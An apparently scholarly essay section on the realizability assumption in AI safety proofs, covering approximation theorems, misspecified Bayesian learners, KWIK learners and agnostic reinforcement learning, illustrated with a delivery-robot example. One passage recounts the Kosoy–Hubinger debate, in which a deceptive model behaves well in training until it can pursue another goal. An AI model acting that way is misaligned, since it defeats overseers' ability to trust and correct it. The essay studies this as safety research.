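The approximation theorems apply only to bounded inputs. The graph of a ReLU network with one input and finitely many units consists of finitely many straight pieces, so beyond some point it is a single straight line. Such a network can match a sine wave closely from 0 to 1,000, but at some larger inputs its error must be at least 1, the wave's amplitude. The history of an agent like Cohen and Hutter's grows without limit, but the theorem for transformers fixes the sequence length in advance, so a longer history may need a different network.

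Within the bounded region, the strength of the guarantee depends on how the theorem measures error. The relaxed assumption in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* requires a policy that is close to the expert's in every state. The transformer theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it bounds only the average error. Cybenko's theorem does cover every point, but only for continuous targets, and the floor's height isn't continuous at the edge of a staircase. If the floor drops three metres at once, a network with a continuous output has to pass through every height in between, so somewhere near the edge it will be wrong by about a metre and a half or more. Adding units can narrow the strip where this happens but cannot remove it. A disaster copy has a similar edge where its reward falls to 0. The problem doesn't arise if the inputs are separate symbols, such as words,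 with nothing in between.

Even where the theorems apply in full, they provide only approximate realizability. For each ε there is a network within ε of the target, but possibly no network that equals it. Assigning prior weight to an exact parameter setting is also a problem, because the parameters vary continuously and a typical prior gives any single setting probability 0. Only a region of settings can have positive weight. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* points out that if the parameters are bounded, a finite number of representatives can approximate the whole class with small error.

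Finally, the theorems prove only that good parameters exist. They give no procedure for finding them, which is computationally hard for some targets.

### How large the network has to be

The number of units needed can be enormous. Suppose the target has d inputs between 0 and 1 and is *Lipschitz* with constant 1, which here means that its value never changes by more than the largest change in any input. One way to approximate it within ε is to divide the input space into cubes of width ε and store one value for each cube. This takes (1/ε)^d values, which is 10²⁰ when d = 20 and ε = 0.1.

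A better network design cannot avoid this for all such targets. A target could have a bump of height 0.05, pointing up or down, on each of the 10²⁰ cubes. An approximation with an error below 0.05 would have to match the direction of every bump, so its parameters would have to store at least 10²⁰ bits of information. At 32 bits each, that is about 3 × 10¹⁸ parameters, three million times as many as in a trillion-parameter network. The transformer theorem has the same problem. For a sequence of five tokens with four numbers each, and a grid spacing of 0.1, the construction needs on the order of 5 × 10²⁰ layers. Yun and colleagues show that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case if the target is only assumed to be continuous.

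Real targets are rarely that irregular, and structure can make these numbers much smaller. Suppose the 20-input target combines its inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one number is left. This takes 19 two-input functions arranged in five levels. If each function is Lipschitz with constant 1 and has its own table, the errors add up over the levels, so each table must be accurate to 0.02. Each table then needs 50 × 50 = 2,500 values, so all 19 need 47,500 instead of 10²⁰.

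Depth lets a network exploit such structure, because later layers can reuse what earlier ones computed. For example, two ReLU units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Repeating the fold in 20 successive layers takes 40 units and produces a zigzag of 2²⁰ straight pieces, a little over a million. With a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so computing the same zigzag takes more than a million units.

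The inputs can also have structure. A small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, but if the robot's camera records only one unchanging corridor, the camera's position and direction determine the whole image. The images then form a set with about three dimensions inside a 3,072-dimensional space. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* proves a bound on the data its learner needs that grows exponentially with this smaller kind of dimension, called the covering dimension, instead of with the raw number of inputs. This helps only while the robot stays in the corridor. A new scene can lie outside the set, and new scenes are where the robot most needs to ask the porter.

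So a network of practical size can represent the truth if the truth has a structure that suits the network. Given how well networks perform, it is plausible that much of the world has such a structure, but this doesn't follow from universal approximation.

A model class large enough to plausibly satisfy realizability can be too large for the methods that the theory covers. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* suggests using neural networks, but warns that the class may then be so large that the paper's exploration strategy becomes inefficient. It recommends more scalable methods for this case, which have no theoretical guarantees.

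### Kosoy and Hubinger on realizability

In 2021, two alignment researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and Evan Hubinger, debated the assumption in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's post about imitation learning. Hubinger doubted that a safety result for Bayesian learners would carry over to networks trained by gradient descent. Kosoy thought it might, and sketched a method that would train a network on many artificial environments, drawn at random from a prior that favours simple ones. The network would receive a small reward for accurate predictions, no reward for querying the user, and a penalty for greatly overestimating the probability of any outcome.

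Kosoy argued that if the network almost never made a bad prediction in training, and the real world was like another draw from the same prior, then the network would be unlikely to make a bad prediction in deployment. Kosoy accepted that the second condition, a realizability assumption, was questionable, but noted that Cohen's Bayesian result also depended on it.

Hubinger replied that realizability hardly helps, because training might more easily find a deceptive model, one that behaves well until it has a chance to pursue some other goal. It would then be "cold comfort" that the class also contains a correct model. Hubinger compared two models that plan in the same way but have different goals. The correct model has to encode everything the designers want, which may be complicated, while the deceptive one can have almost any simple goal, since it will behave well in training regardless.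 A search that favours simplicity would therefore tend to find the deceptive model first.

Kosoy objected that a model can wait for its chance only if it can tell deployment from training, which it can't do if both are drawn from the same prior. Kosoy suspected that Hubinger was really assuming that realizability is false, and argued that, if so, Hubinger should concede that the main weakness of Cohen's result was realizability, not the difference between deep learning and Bayesian inference.

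Hubinger and Kosoy disagreed partly because they defined realizability differently. Hubinger had taken it to mean only that the true model has a prior probability above zero. Kosoy used a stronger definition, in which the guarantees scale with that probability, so one can reason as if the real environment had been drawn from the prior. Hubinger agreed that realizability, defined this way, was the source of the difficulty, but seriously questioned whether the assumption would apply in practice.

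Network capacity doesn't settle the question under either definition. More capacity can help put a correct model in the class, but Hubinger objects that training may choose a different one. Kosoy's argument requires the real world to resemble the artificial environments, and more capacity can't make it do so. For example, if every artificial building has level floors, a larger network still won't have trained on stairs.

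Cohen was more optimistic about the search, expecting that any predictor good enough to count as generally intelligent would consider every model a human could think of. Hubinger disagreed, arguing that local search finds only the well-performing model that is easiest to reach.

In response to Hubinger's point that successful architectures suit particular kinds of data, Kosoy also wrote that transformers may not be so specialized, since they are Turing complete. But Kosoy added that although transformers can express any program, they can't effectively learn every program, for computational reasons. Kosoy still took Turing completeness as a hint that transformers can learn some large and fairly simple class of hypotheses. For realizability to hold for a trained agent, the truth would have to be in that class, which is smaller than the class of everything a transformer can express.

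## When the class holds only a near-correct model

The approximation theorems guarantee a network close to the truth, but usually not equal to it. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof and the proofs for the imitation learner and the guardrail all track the posterior weight of the exact truth, so none covers this case directly. Standard inequalities extend the proofs to a nearly correct model only if its error is extremely small. If the error is larger, Bayesian updating can discard that model, even though it is the only one that would have kept the agent safe.

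### How much error a guarantee can absorb

An outcome x has true probability μ(x), and a model gives it probability m(x). The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average of ln(μ(x)/m(x)) over outcomes drawn from μ. It equals the average extra logarithmic loss from predicting with the model instead of the true probabilities, and it is 0 only if the two agree. A model's *per-step error*, ε, is the KL divergence of its next prediction, averaged over the steps of the agent's life. For example, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.57 when the coin is fair has an error of about 0.01 nats per flip.

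Let m be a near-correct model in the class, with positive prior weight. Suppose a safety guarantee would fail with probability at most δ if m were the true environment. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between the real environment and m over a whole history is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, which comes to εT over T steps. The agent's own choices add nothing, because it follows the same policy in both environments. By Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions have a KL divergence of D, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(D/2). A failure of the guarantee is such an event, so in the real environment its probability is at most

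δ + √(εT/2).

For the pessimistic agent, δ is the bound from Cohen and Hutter's theorem with m in place of the truth, and the class must contain the disaster copies of m.

The extra term grows quickly. To keep it below 1% over a million steps, ε can be at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. If each step were one flip of a fair coin, the model's probability for heads would have to lie between 0.49999 and 0.50001. The bound is fairly tight, since over a million flips, a coin with a 0.50001 probability of heads is about 0.8 percentage points more likely than a fair one to land heads more than half the time.

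The model's error ε can be somewhat larger if the guarantee has a smaller chance δ of failing under m. Suppose the guarantee would fail only once in a million lifetimes if m were true. The real probability of failure could reach 1% only if the total divergence εT were at least 0.08 nats, so an ε of 8 × 10⁻⁸ is small enough. That is 400 times the earlier figure, but the pessimistic agent needs a 1 − β that is 10,000 times smaller than a δ of 1% would require. Lowering δ further, to one in a trillion, only raises the allowed ε to about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

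The imitation learner tolerates more error because the mentor's policy affects the history only when the learner queries, so the number of queries replaces T. In the travel agency example, which averaged 487 queries per run, a model of the employee could be off by about 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats per query for an extra 1%. The transferred guarantee would then compare the learner with that model, so the learner could still take an action that the model allows but the employee would never take.

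These calculations use only standard inequalities. The closest published version appears to be in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which combines an average per-step error with Pinsker's inequality to study how far a language model's long outputs can drift from real text. The paper concludes that in the worst case, even high accuracy may guarantee little about a model's long outputs. It also measures the drift in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from that year. When GPT-2 predicted human text, its uncertainty about the next word was equivalent to a choice among about 24 equally likely words. The figure was 61 for text that it had generated itself.

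GPT-2's low error on human text did not carry over to its own text, and an agent faces the same problem. The ε in the bound is an average over the histories the agent produces in the real environment, so a low error on recorded deliveries does not guarantee a low ε if the robot later leaves the recorded routes. If the robot has any chance of falling, a map that gives a fall zero probability has infinite KL divergence.

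Model error harms prediction much less. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter considered a class that lacks the truth but contains a nearby model with prior weight w and a total KL divergence of at most c. The Bayesian average then has a total error of at most ln(1/w) + c, the same bound as if the truth were in the class with weight w · e^(−c).

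If ε is 0.01, c is 10,000 after a million steps. This is harmless for prediction, since the average error is barely above 0.01 nats per step. But the safety bounds divide by the prior weight of the truth, and e^(−10,000) is about 10⁻⁴³⁴³. Even if a proof allowed designers to use Hutter's substitute weight in those bounds, the result would be useless.

### A better predictor without the staircase

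A small average error can also remove the safer model from consideration. Suppose a robot in a second building has only two models, with equal prior weights. Model A includes a staircase, but at each step it gives a probability of 0.57 to the lift being busy, when the correct figure is 0.5. Model B is exactly right about the lift but has level floor where the stairs begin. So far, the robot has worked only in parts of the building where the two models differ only about the lift.

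Model A loses about 0.01 nats per step, so the odds in favour of model B typically grow by a factor of e^0.01 per step. They reach 99 to 1 after ln(99)/0.01 steps, or about 460, although chance can shift this by a few hundred steps either way. Model A then has less than 1% of the posterior, and a top set with β = 0.99 contains only model B. If the shortest route crosses the stairs, the robot takes it without querying anyone.

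The martingale argument no longer applies to model A, because it works only for the model that generates the data. When the data come from the true distribution, the μ(x) in Bayes' rule no longer cancels against model A's probability. Once model B has nearly all the weight, the expected reciprocal of model A's weight grows by about 2% per step.

More caution only delays model A's removal from the top set. Each tenfold reduction in 1 − β keeps it there for about 230 more steps, so with β at 0.999999 it typically lasts about 1,400 steps. Starting model A with a million times the weight of model B has a similar effect. To keep model A in the top set for a million steps, 1 − β would have to be around 10⁻⁴³⁴³. The imitation learner and the guardrail, which drop hypotheses whose relative weight falls below α, would lose model A at the same rate per observation.

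This is all consistent with the transfer bound. With an ε of 0.01, √(εT/2) reaches 1 after 200 steps, so the guarantee for model A becomes vacuous well before the robot abandons that model. Model B's error is 0 only if the robot never drives onto the stairs.

In *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Muehlebach, He and Jordan (2025) analyse agents that learn to control an unknown system without resets. They assume realizability, but say the assumption is easy to relax if a single candidate model is closest to the true dynamics across all states and actions. The second building does not meet this condition, because model B is closer at the lift and model A is closer at the stairs.

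### Where the posterior settles

The robot's preference for model B is an instance of a general result that Robert Berk proved in 1966. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) describes it for independent observations from a fixed distribution. As data accumulate, and under some regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. By the law of large numbers, each model's average loss per observation approaches its expected loss, so the log-odds between two models grow at a rate per observation equal to the difference between their divergences.

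An agent's observations are not independent draws, since they depend on what it does. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends the theorem to this case. The posterior concentrates on models whose divergence, weighted by how often the learner has taken each action, is close to the smallest possible. An action the robot has never taken therefore has no weight in the comparison. If the robot avoids the stairs out of caution, it never collects the evidence that would have favoured model A.

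More data generally does not help. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that data reduces the influence of a poor prior in models with finitely many parameters, but not the effect of a wrong model. The spread of the posterior also becomes unreliable. Under standard conditions, a correctly specified model with enough data gives 95% intervals that contain the true value about 95% of the time. If the model is misspecified, the posterior still narrows around the closest model, but its width no longer matches how much the estimate would vary across datasets. An agent that uses the spread of its posterior to decide when to query can therefore be very sure of a wrong model.

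In a remark on their theorem for independent data, Bengio and colleagues say that if the true theory is missing, the theories closest to it in KL divergence can take its place, and the posterior converges on them. The guardrail's bound would then concern the probability of harm under the closest theory, which may be very different from the true probability. In the second building, the closest theory is model B, under which crossing the stairs is safe. The remark does not extend to data that depend on the agent's behaviour, where their results still require positive prior weight on the true theory. They list as open problems how to work with partial theories, so that no single theory has to be right about everything, and how to correct conservatively for a learned predictor's errors.

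### When the posterior misses even the best model

With infinitely many hypotheses, the posterior may never converge on the closest one, no matter how much data there is. Grünwald and Langford constructed such a case in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*.

The task is to predict a yes-or-no label. In one version, the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, and each of infinitely many others is wrong 35% of the time. These inferior classifiers are always right on the 30% of examples that are easy, and their predictions on the rest are independent coin flips. After 1,000 examples, about 700 of them hard, roughly one in 2⁷⁰⁰ of the inferior classifiers will have a perfect record by luck. The prior falls off slowly along the list of classifiers, so the first lucky one has a prior probability of about 2⁻⁷⁰⁰. The best classifier's mistakes reduce its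 likelihood by a larger factor, about 2⁷²², so the lucky classifier has the higher posterior probability, although it will still be wrong on 35% of new examples. As more data arrive, it makes mistakes, and another lucky classifier from further down the list replaces it.

Averaging over the posterior does no better, and the error rate can exceed the best classifier's by up to about 16 percentage points, even when the best classifier starts with almost all the prior weight. If the best classifier's probability model were exactly right, any positive prior weight would be enough for the posterior to concentrate on it. But each model in the example gives its classifier the same error rate on every input, and none of the models is exactly right.

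Grünwald and Langford also prove a version with a single fixed error rate, which leaves only a countable list of models. The remark by Bengio and colleagues therefore needs further conditions if the list of theories is infinite. Convergence does hold for sufficiently simple classes, including fixed-size ReLU networks. For these networks, the posterior should eventually recover, but that can take a very long time.

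Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, demonstrated the delay in an ordinary statistical problem. They fitted linear models that predict a number from up to 50 inputs, of which only four mattered. Every model assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, but half the data points had no noise, with every input and the output equal to 0, and the other half had twice the assumed noise variance. The class still contained the correct formula for the average output, and the model with this formula was the closest in KL divergence.

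Standard Bayesian inference nevertheless put most of its weight on needlessly complex models. Over the first 100 data points, its average squared error was about three times that of the best model, and it overestimated its own accuracy. It recovered only with much more data. When the noise really was constant, the same method did very well.

A simpler example from the paper helps explain this. Suppose the only hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 80% of the time or 20% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, the chance that the wrong hypothesis fits the data better after 50 flips is about 0.002%. If the true figure is 60%, the 80% hypothesis is still closer to the truth, but the chance that the other fits better is about 10%. With thousands of competing hypotheses, some of the poor ones are likely to fit better by luck.

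In the regression experiment, a mixture of poor models also predicted the data with lower logarithmic loss than any single model in the class. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" when the mixture differs substantially from every individual model, and "benign" otherwise. The distinction matters for a pessimistic agent because it plans with the individual models in its top set. Hutter's prediction bound covers only the mixture, so all the models in the top set could be poor even when the mixture predicts well.

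### Slowing the update down

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is a *tempered posterior*, which raises each model's likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior weight. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by testing several values on the data in order. At each point it measures the expected loss of a single model drawn at random from the tempered posterior, rather than the loss of the whole mixture. A value of η that spreads weight over many poor models therefore scores badly, even if their mixture predicts well. In the regression experiments, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the noise assumption was false, and almost as well when it was true.

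Tempering would help less in the second building. With an exponent of η, model A loses 0.01η nats per step, so it stays in the top set 1/η times as long. At η = 0.4, roughly the value SafeBayes chose in one of the regression examples, it stays for about 1,150 steps. Keeping it there for a million steps would require an η of about 0.0005, and a million observations would then have only about as much influence as 460 do under Bayes' rule. The robot would also be slow to discard models with imaginary hazards.

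SafeBayes would not produce such a small exponent anyway. It lowers η substantially only when the posterior fails to concentrate, and here the posterior quickly concentrates on a model that predicts the available data perfectly. Jewson reviews other methods, which choose the exponent so that the spread of the posterior matches how much estimates would vary between datasets. These methods can correct overconfidence about quantities the data measure, but the robot's data contain no information about the stairs.

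### Whether a larger class solves the problem

A defender of large model classes can reply that the second building is an artificial case. A class large enough to contain models A and B would presumably also contain a model C, which combines model B's lift with model A's staircase. Model C predicts the ordinary data exactly as well as model B, so the ratio of their weights stays constant while the robot avoids the stairs. If adding the staircase makes the program ten bits longer, model C has about a thousandth of model B's weight. The top set would then exclude model C at a β of 0.99 but include it at 0.9995.

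Cohen and Hutter's disaster copies apply this idea systematically. Let E be the act of driving onto the first stair. Model B's disaster copy for E keeps the pessimistic robot off the stairs equally well, even though it is not a correct account of a staircase.

The argument also works when every model is somewhat wrong. Suppose each model in the class has its own copy for E, with at least a fraction c of the original's prior weight. As in the original proof, the ratio of a model's posterior weight to its copy's stays fixed until E happens. Until then, the copies together hold at least c/(1 + c) of the posterior, no matter which models have the most weight. If 1 − β is no larger than that, the top set contains at least one copy, and the agent itself doesn't cause E. This step of the proof doesn't require the truth to be in the class, and the true model doesn't appear in the Golden Handcuffs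 agent's safety bound for a similar reason.

So the pessimistic agent's safety result can hold even when the truth is not in the class, as long as every model has a disaster copy with a guaranteed share of its weight. That share is tiny for events that take a long program to recognize, and 1 − β has to be about as small. The result that the agent eventually performs as well as its mentor still assumes that the truth is in the class. The imitation learner and the guardrail have no disaster copies, so they depend on the class containing something like model C.

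Model C also predicted the lift exactly, but a real class is unlikely to contain a model that does. If every model has some error, a model with the staircase can stay in the top set only if it predicts ordinary data almost as well as the best model without it. At β = 0.99, it can fall behind by about 4.6 nats in total, or 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ nats per step over a million steps. In a class of networks of limited size, a network without a staircase may use the spare parameters to predict the lift a little better. An advantage of 10⁻⁵ nats per step would push the network with the staircase out of the top set before the million steps are over.

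Enlarging the class can make matters worse. Grünwald and van Ommen repeated their experiment with up to 100 inputs instead of 50. The additional models did no harm when the noise assumption was true, but when it was false, standard Bayes needed much more data to recover. Existing theory does not rule this out in general. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) studies where posteriors concentrate in very large misspecified classes, but Grünwald and van Ommen note that theorems of this kind need substantially stronger conditions than theorems for correct models.

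The defender's reply therefore works if the larger class includes the truth, or a model with the hazard that predicts ordinary data as well as any rival. Jewson cautions that even some very complex models can be misspecified. For a neural network, the approximation theorems show at most that the network can represent a model with the hazard, not that this model would predict ordinary data as well as its rivals or that its disaster copies would have a guaranteed share of the weight.

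## Query-based learners that tolerate approximation error

A Bayesian agent can gradually lose its safest model if another model predicts ordinary data slightly better. Some learners don't weigh hypotheses. They query whenever their remaining hypotheses disagree, and their guarantees directly limit the number of queries. Misspecification harms the standard version even more, because the learner deletes a hypothesis after a single wrong prediction. Relaxed versions can tolerate some error but may give less accurate answers or need far more queries.

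### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined the standard version, the *KWIK learner*. The learner has a class H of functions, one of which is correct. At each step it receives an input and either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". It must meet two conditions.

- Every prediction must be within ε of the correct output. One worse prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
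- The number of "I don't know" answers in a run must stay below a bound that depends on ε, δ and H, but not on the length of the run.

After answering "I don't know", the learner observes the correct output, sometimes with noise. For an agent with a mentor, this means querying the mentor. The guarantee has to hold even if an adversary picks the inputs, which suits agents because their actions affect which inputs they see next.

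If H is finite and the answers contain no noise, the learner can use *enumeration*. It keeps every hypothesis that has matched all the answers so far. If these all give the same prediction, the learner uses it; otherwise it queries and deletes the hypotheses that were wrong. Each query removes at least one hypothesis but never the correct one, so the learner makes at most |H| − 1 queries and no mistakes.

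Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever another regular, the peacemaker, is absent. The owner wants to predict whether there will be a fight based on who is in the bar. Ten regulars can form 1,024 different groups, but there are only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so 89 queries are enough.

Noise makes queries less informative. The paper's bound for estimating a biased coin's probability of landing heads to within 0.05, with 99% confidence, is about 1,060 queries. *reliable prediction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, adds that any such bound is hard to prove for classes more complicated than a small set of experts or the linear predictors. Neural networks are far more complicated than either.

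### One wrong elimination

Suppose the bar has four regulars, Ann, Ben, Cora and Dev, which gives 12 hypotheses about who is the instigator and who is the peacemaker. Ann starts fights and Ben prevents them, except that a fight breaks out anyway when the group is exactly Ann, Ben and Cora. No hypothesis in the class includes this exception, but the hypothesis that Ann is the instigator and Ben the peacemaker is still correct for 15 of the 16 possible groups.

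On the first evening, Ann, Ben and Cora come in. The hypotheses make different predictions, so the learner queries and observes a fight. It deletes the nearly correct hypothesis, which predicted peace, and keeps only the three in which Dev is the peacemaker. On the second evening, Ann and Ben come in and there is no fight. This rules out Ann and Ben as instigators and leaves only the hypothesis that Cora starts fights and Dev prevents them. That hypothesis is wrong about 5 of the 16 groups, including Ann on her own. Because it is the only one left, the learner never queries again.

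Li and colleagues require the limit on queries to hold even when the truth is outside the class, although the predictions may then be inaccurate. A safety guarantee should instead require accurate predictions, even if the learner has to exceed that limit. The enumeration algorithm can detect misspecification if it runs out of hypotheses, but in the bar example it stops observing outcomes before that happens. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, notes that the accuracy condition makes no sense without realizability and has to be relaxed. Li and colleagues left open how to do so.

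### Allowing mistakes

One relaxation lets the learner make a few mistakes. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 floor squares is a drop and the rest are level. A learner that must never be wrong may have to ask about 1,023 squares, but one that is allowed a single mistake needs no queries, because it can assume every square is level until one turns out to be the drop.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, worked out this tradeoff for finite classes with yes-or-no answers. If the learner may make one mistake, it queries only when at least √|H| surviving hypotheses support each answer, and otherwise predicts the majority answer. Each query eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses, so the learner makes at most √|H| queries before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, so ordinary enumeration can finish with fewer than √|H| more queries.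 A refinement lowers the total from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|), and with k mistakes the bound is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). For a million hypotheses, the bounds are 999,999 queries with no mistakes, about 1,414 with one and 300 with two.

These savings are of little use to the robot because they come from following the majority when only a few hypotheses disagree, and the staircase may be in only a few of the maps. The learner also cannot choose which mistake it makes. The method doesn't help with misspecification either, since it still deletes a hypothesis after one error.

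A better repair is to allow each hypothesis some errors before deleting it. Suppose the best hypothesis is wrong at most m times in the whole run. If the learner deletes a hypothesis only after m + 1 errors, the best one always survives. Each query counts an error against at least one surviving hypothesis, so there are at most (m + 1)|H| − 1 queries. When the survivors agree, the learner's prediction matches the best hypothesis's, so the learner makes at most m mistakes.

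With four regulars and m = 1, the learner makes at most 23 queries, up from 11. But m counts evenings, so one allowed error isn't enough if Ann, Ben and Cora come in together every Friday. A hypothesis that is wrong 1% of the time makes about 10,000 errors in a million steps, which raises the bound for 12 hypotheses to about 120,000 queries. The number of queries then grows with the length of the run, which the KWIK definition was meant to rule out.

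### Agnostic KWIK learning

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, extend the framework to classes that can only approximate the environment. They prove that an efficient learner in this setting still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but find that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems.

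In the standard way of using KWIK learners for reinforcement learning, the agent assumes the maximum reward wherever the learner answers "I don't know". This encourages the agent to try whatever it cannot predict, and the limit on the number of "I don't know" answers limits how long it explores. This efficiency result therefore applies to an agent that seeks out unfamiliar situations, which is dangerous if some mistakes are irreversible. An agent with a mentor would instead hand over control in those situations.

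The example of a finite class H shows how approximation error affects a learner's accuracy guarantee. Suppose one hypothesis is within D of the truth on every input, and the learner is given D. The learner keeps only the hypotheses that have been within D of every answer, so it never removes the near-correct one. If the highest and lowest predictions of the remaining hypotheses are at most 2D apart, it predicts the midpoint, which is within D of the near-correct hypothesis and so within 2D of the truth. If they are more than 2D apart, it queries. No answer can be within D of both, so each query removes at least one hypothesis. The learner needs at most |H| − 1 queries, as before, but its predictions are only guaranteed to be within 2D of the truth.

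A learner may need unlimited queries to guarantee an error below 2D, even with only two hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis predicts a harm probability of 0.1 for every action, the other predicts 0.2, and D = 0.05. If every query returns 0.15, either hypothesis could still be the one that is within D of the truth. The true value for the next action could then be as low as 0.05 if the lower hypothesis is near-correct, or as high as 0.25 if the higher one is. The learner can predict 0.15 without querying and guarantee an error of at most 0.1, but to guarantee 0.09 it has to query every new action. If one of the hypotheses were exactly right, a single query would identify it.

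This depends on choosing D well. If the designers set it too low, the learner can delete the near-correct hypothesis, as in the bar. A value high enough to be safe may make the 2D guarantee worthless. The error must also be small for every input, so a single missing staircase can raise D to 1.

### How small errors grow

In larger classes, a learner has to generalize from the inputs it has queried to other inputs, and this can multiply the error. Li and colleagues consider an agent that learns the costs of routes. The cost of each stretch is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights. If a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1, the agent can infer that a stretch with features (0, 1, 1) costs 2 without visiting it. With d features and no noise, d queries are enough to predict every cost.

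If each true cost can differ from the weighted sum by up to D, the prediction for the third stretch can be off by 3D, since all three costs may contain an error. The multiplier can be much larger than 3. An agent that has observed a stretch with features (0.01, 0, 0) and extrapolates to (1, 0, 0) multiplies the error in its observation by 100.

Choosing the observations carefully keeps the multiplier to around √d, but getting much better accuracy may require trying almost every action. Suppose a robot has a million actions, each described by 1,400 features. In 1,400 dimensions, a million directions can all be nearly perpendicular, with the cosine between any two of them between −0.2 and 0.2. Let each action have one of these directions as its features, and let one action have a reward of 0.5 and all the others zero. A linear function that points in the direction of the good action predicts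 0.5 for it and between −0.1 and 0.1 for the rest. The class therefore contains a model that is within 0.1 of the true reward for every action.

That model would identify the good action immediately, but the robot has no quick way to find the model. Each failed trial rules out only one action, so a random search takes half a million trials on average. If some linear function were exactly right, 1,400 trials would be enough. Choosing observations carefully doesn't help either, because an error of √1,400 × 0.1, or about 3.7, is useless when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The same calculation applies if the 0.5 is a probability of harm. A robot that has to know which action is dangerous would have to ask the porter about nearly all of them.

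A sequence of decisions quickly produces this many options, since 20 left-or-right turns in a row give 1,048,576 routes. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (2020) analyses an algorithm for such problems that works backwards from the last step. The proof that the algorithm finds the best action in each state it explores uses value estimates accurate to within half the gap between the best and second-best actions. Half the gap is 0.25 in the example above, so with a multiplier of 37, the class's own error would have to be below about 0.007 instead of 0.1.

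Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, point to results of this kind when they call realizability a "fragile" assumption that rarely holds in practice. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a more favourable result, a method that finds a near-optimal policy even though the real system is outside the class. The method requires some model to achieve low training error. It also requires a good exploration distribution, meaning data from the situations a good policy would encounter, so in the robot example someone would have to supply data from the stairs.

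### When the mentor's policy is outside the class

Jia and colleagues study agnostic guarantees for learners that have a class of policies but no models of the environment. In the worst case, the number of trials needed to come close to the best policy in the class grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

How bad this gets depends on what Jia and colleagues call the *spanning capacity* of the class, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can together reach at a single step of any deterministic environment. Suppose each policy in a class turns right in one state, different for each policy, and left everywhere else. Even if there are billions of these policies, the spanning capacity over 20 steps is only 21, because each route contains at most one right turn. If the class instead contains every policy that turns left or right, its spanning capacity over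 20 steps is 1,048,576.

A small spanning capacity is necessary and sufficient for efficient learning when the learner has a simulator that it can restart from any state. Without a simulator, it is necessary but not sufficient, and Jia and colleagues add a further condition on the class.

Large neural networks do badly by this measure. A network can follow any one of the million routes if it produces the right turn in 20 states, and the construction by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) for fitting arbitrary labels does this with 40 parameters plus one for each input number. A policy network of ordinary size therefore has the largest possible spanning capacity over 20 steps, and over many more. This makes the agnostic problem as hard as it can be, and it results from the same flexibility that makes realizability plausible.

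A mentor helps a lot if the mentor's policy is in the class. Suppose only one of the million routes leads to the parcel's destination, and the porter knows which one. The robot can learn the route by asking the porter at each of the 20 turns.

Now suppose the porter always takes a lift that the robot cannot operate. The porter reaches the destination every time, and one of the robot's own routes does too. But whenever the robot asks, the porter answers "take the lift", which doesn't help the robot find that route. The robot must again try up to a million routes. Letting the porter deliver every parcel would be safe, but the number of queries would never fall.

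### Imitation in language models

*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for learning from demonstrations. In its worst case, the expert's answers are all correct, but each has only a 1/C probability of being one the student model can produce. Only those answers help the student learn, so the number of demonstrations it needs grows in proportion to C. When the expert's policy is in the student's class, C is 1.

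They also tested language models. In *offline* imitation, the student trains on a fixed set of the expert's responses. In *online* imitation, the student writes its own responses and learns from the probability the expert assigns to each, which amounts to querying the expert about every response.

To guarantee realizability, Zhang, Gai and colleagues trained a small model on a task by reinforcement learning and used the trained model as the expert. The student was a copy of the model from before this training, so some setting of its parameters reproduces the expert exactly. They did this for Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target, and for two collections of mathematics problems, with models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Offline imitation matched the expert in each case, and online imitation was neither more accurate nor faster to train.

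Other students trained offline on material from outside sources. For Countdown, they trained on bare correct solutions. For the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, they trained on responses by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that solves over 95% of them. These students performed much worse than their experts. Those trained on DeepSeek's responses also lost more than 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while students with a realizable expert lost at most half a point.

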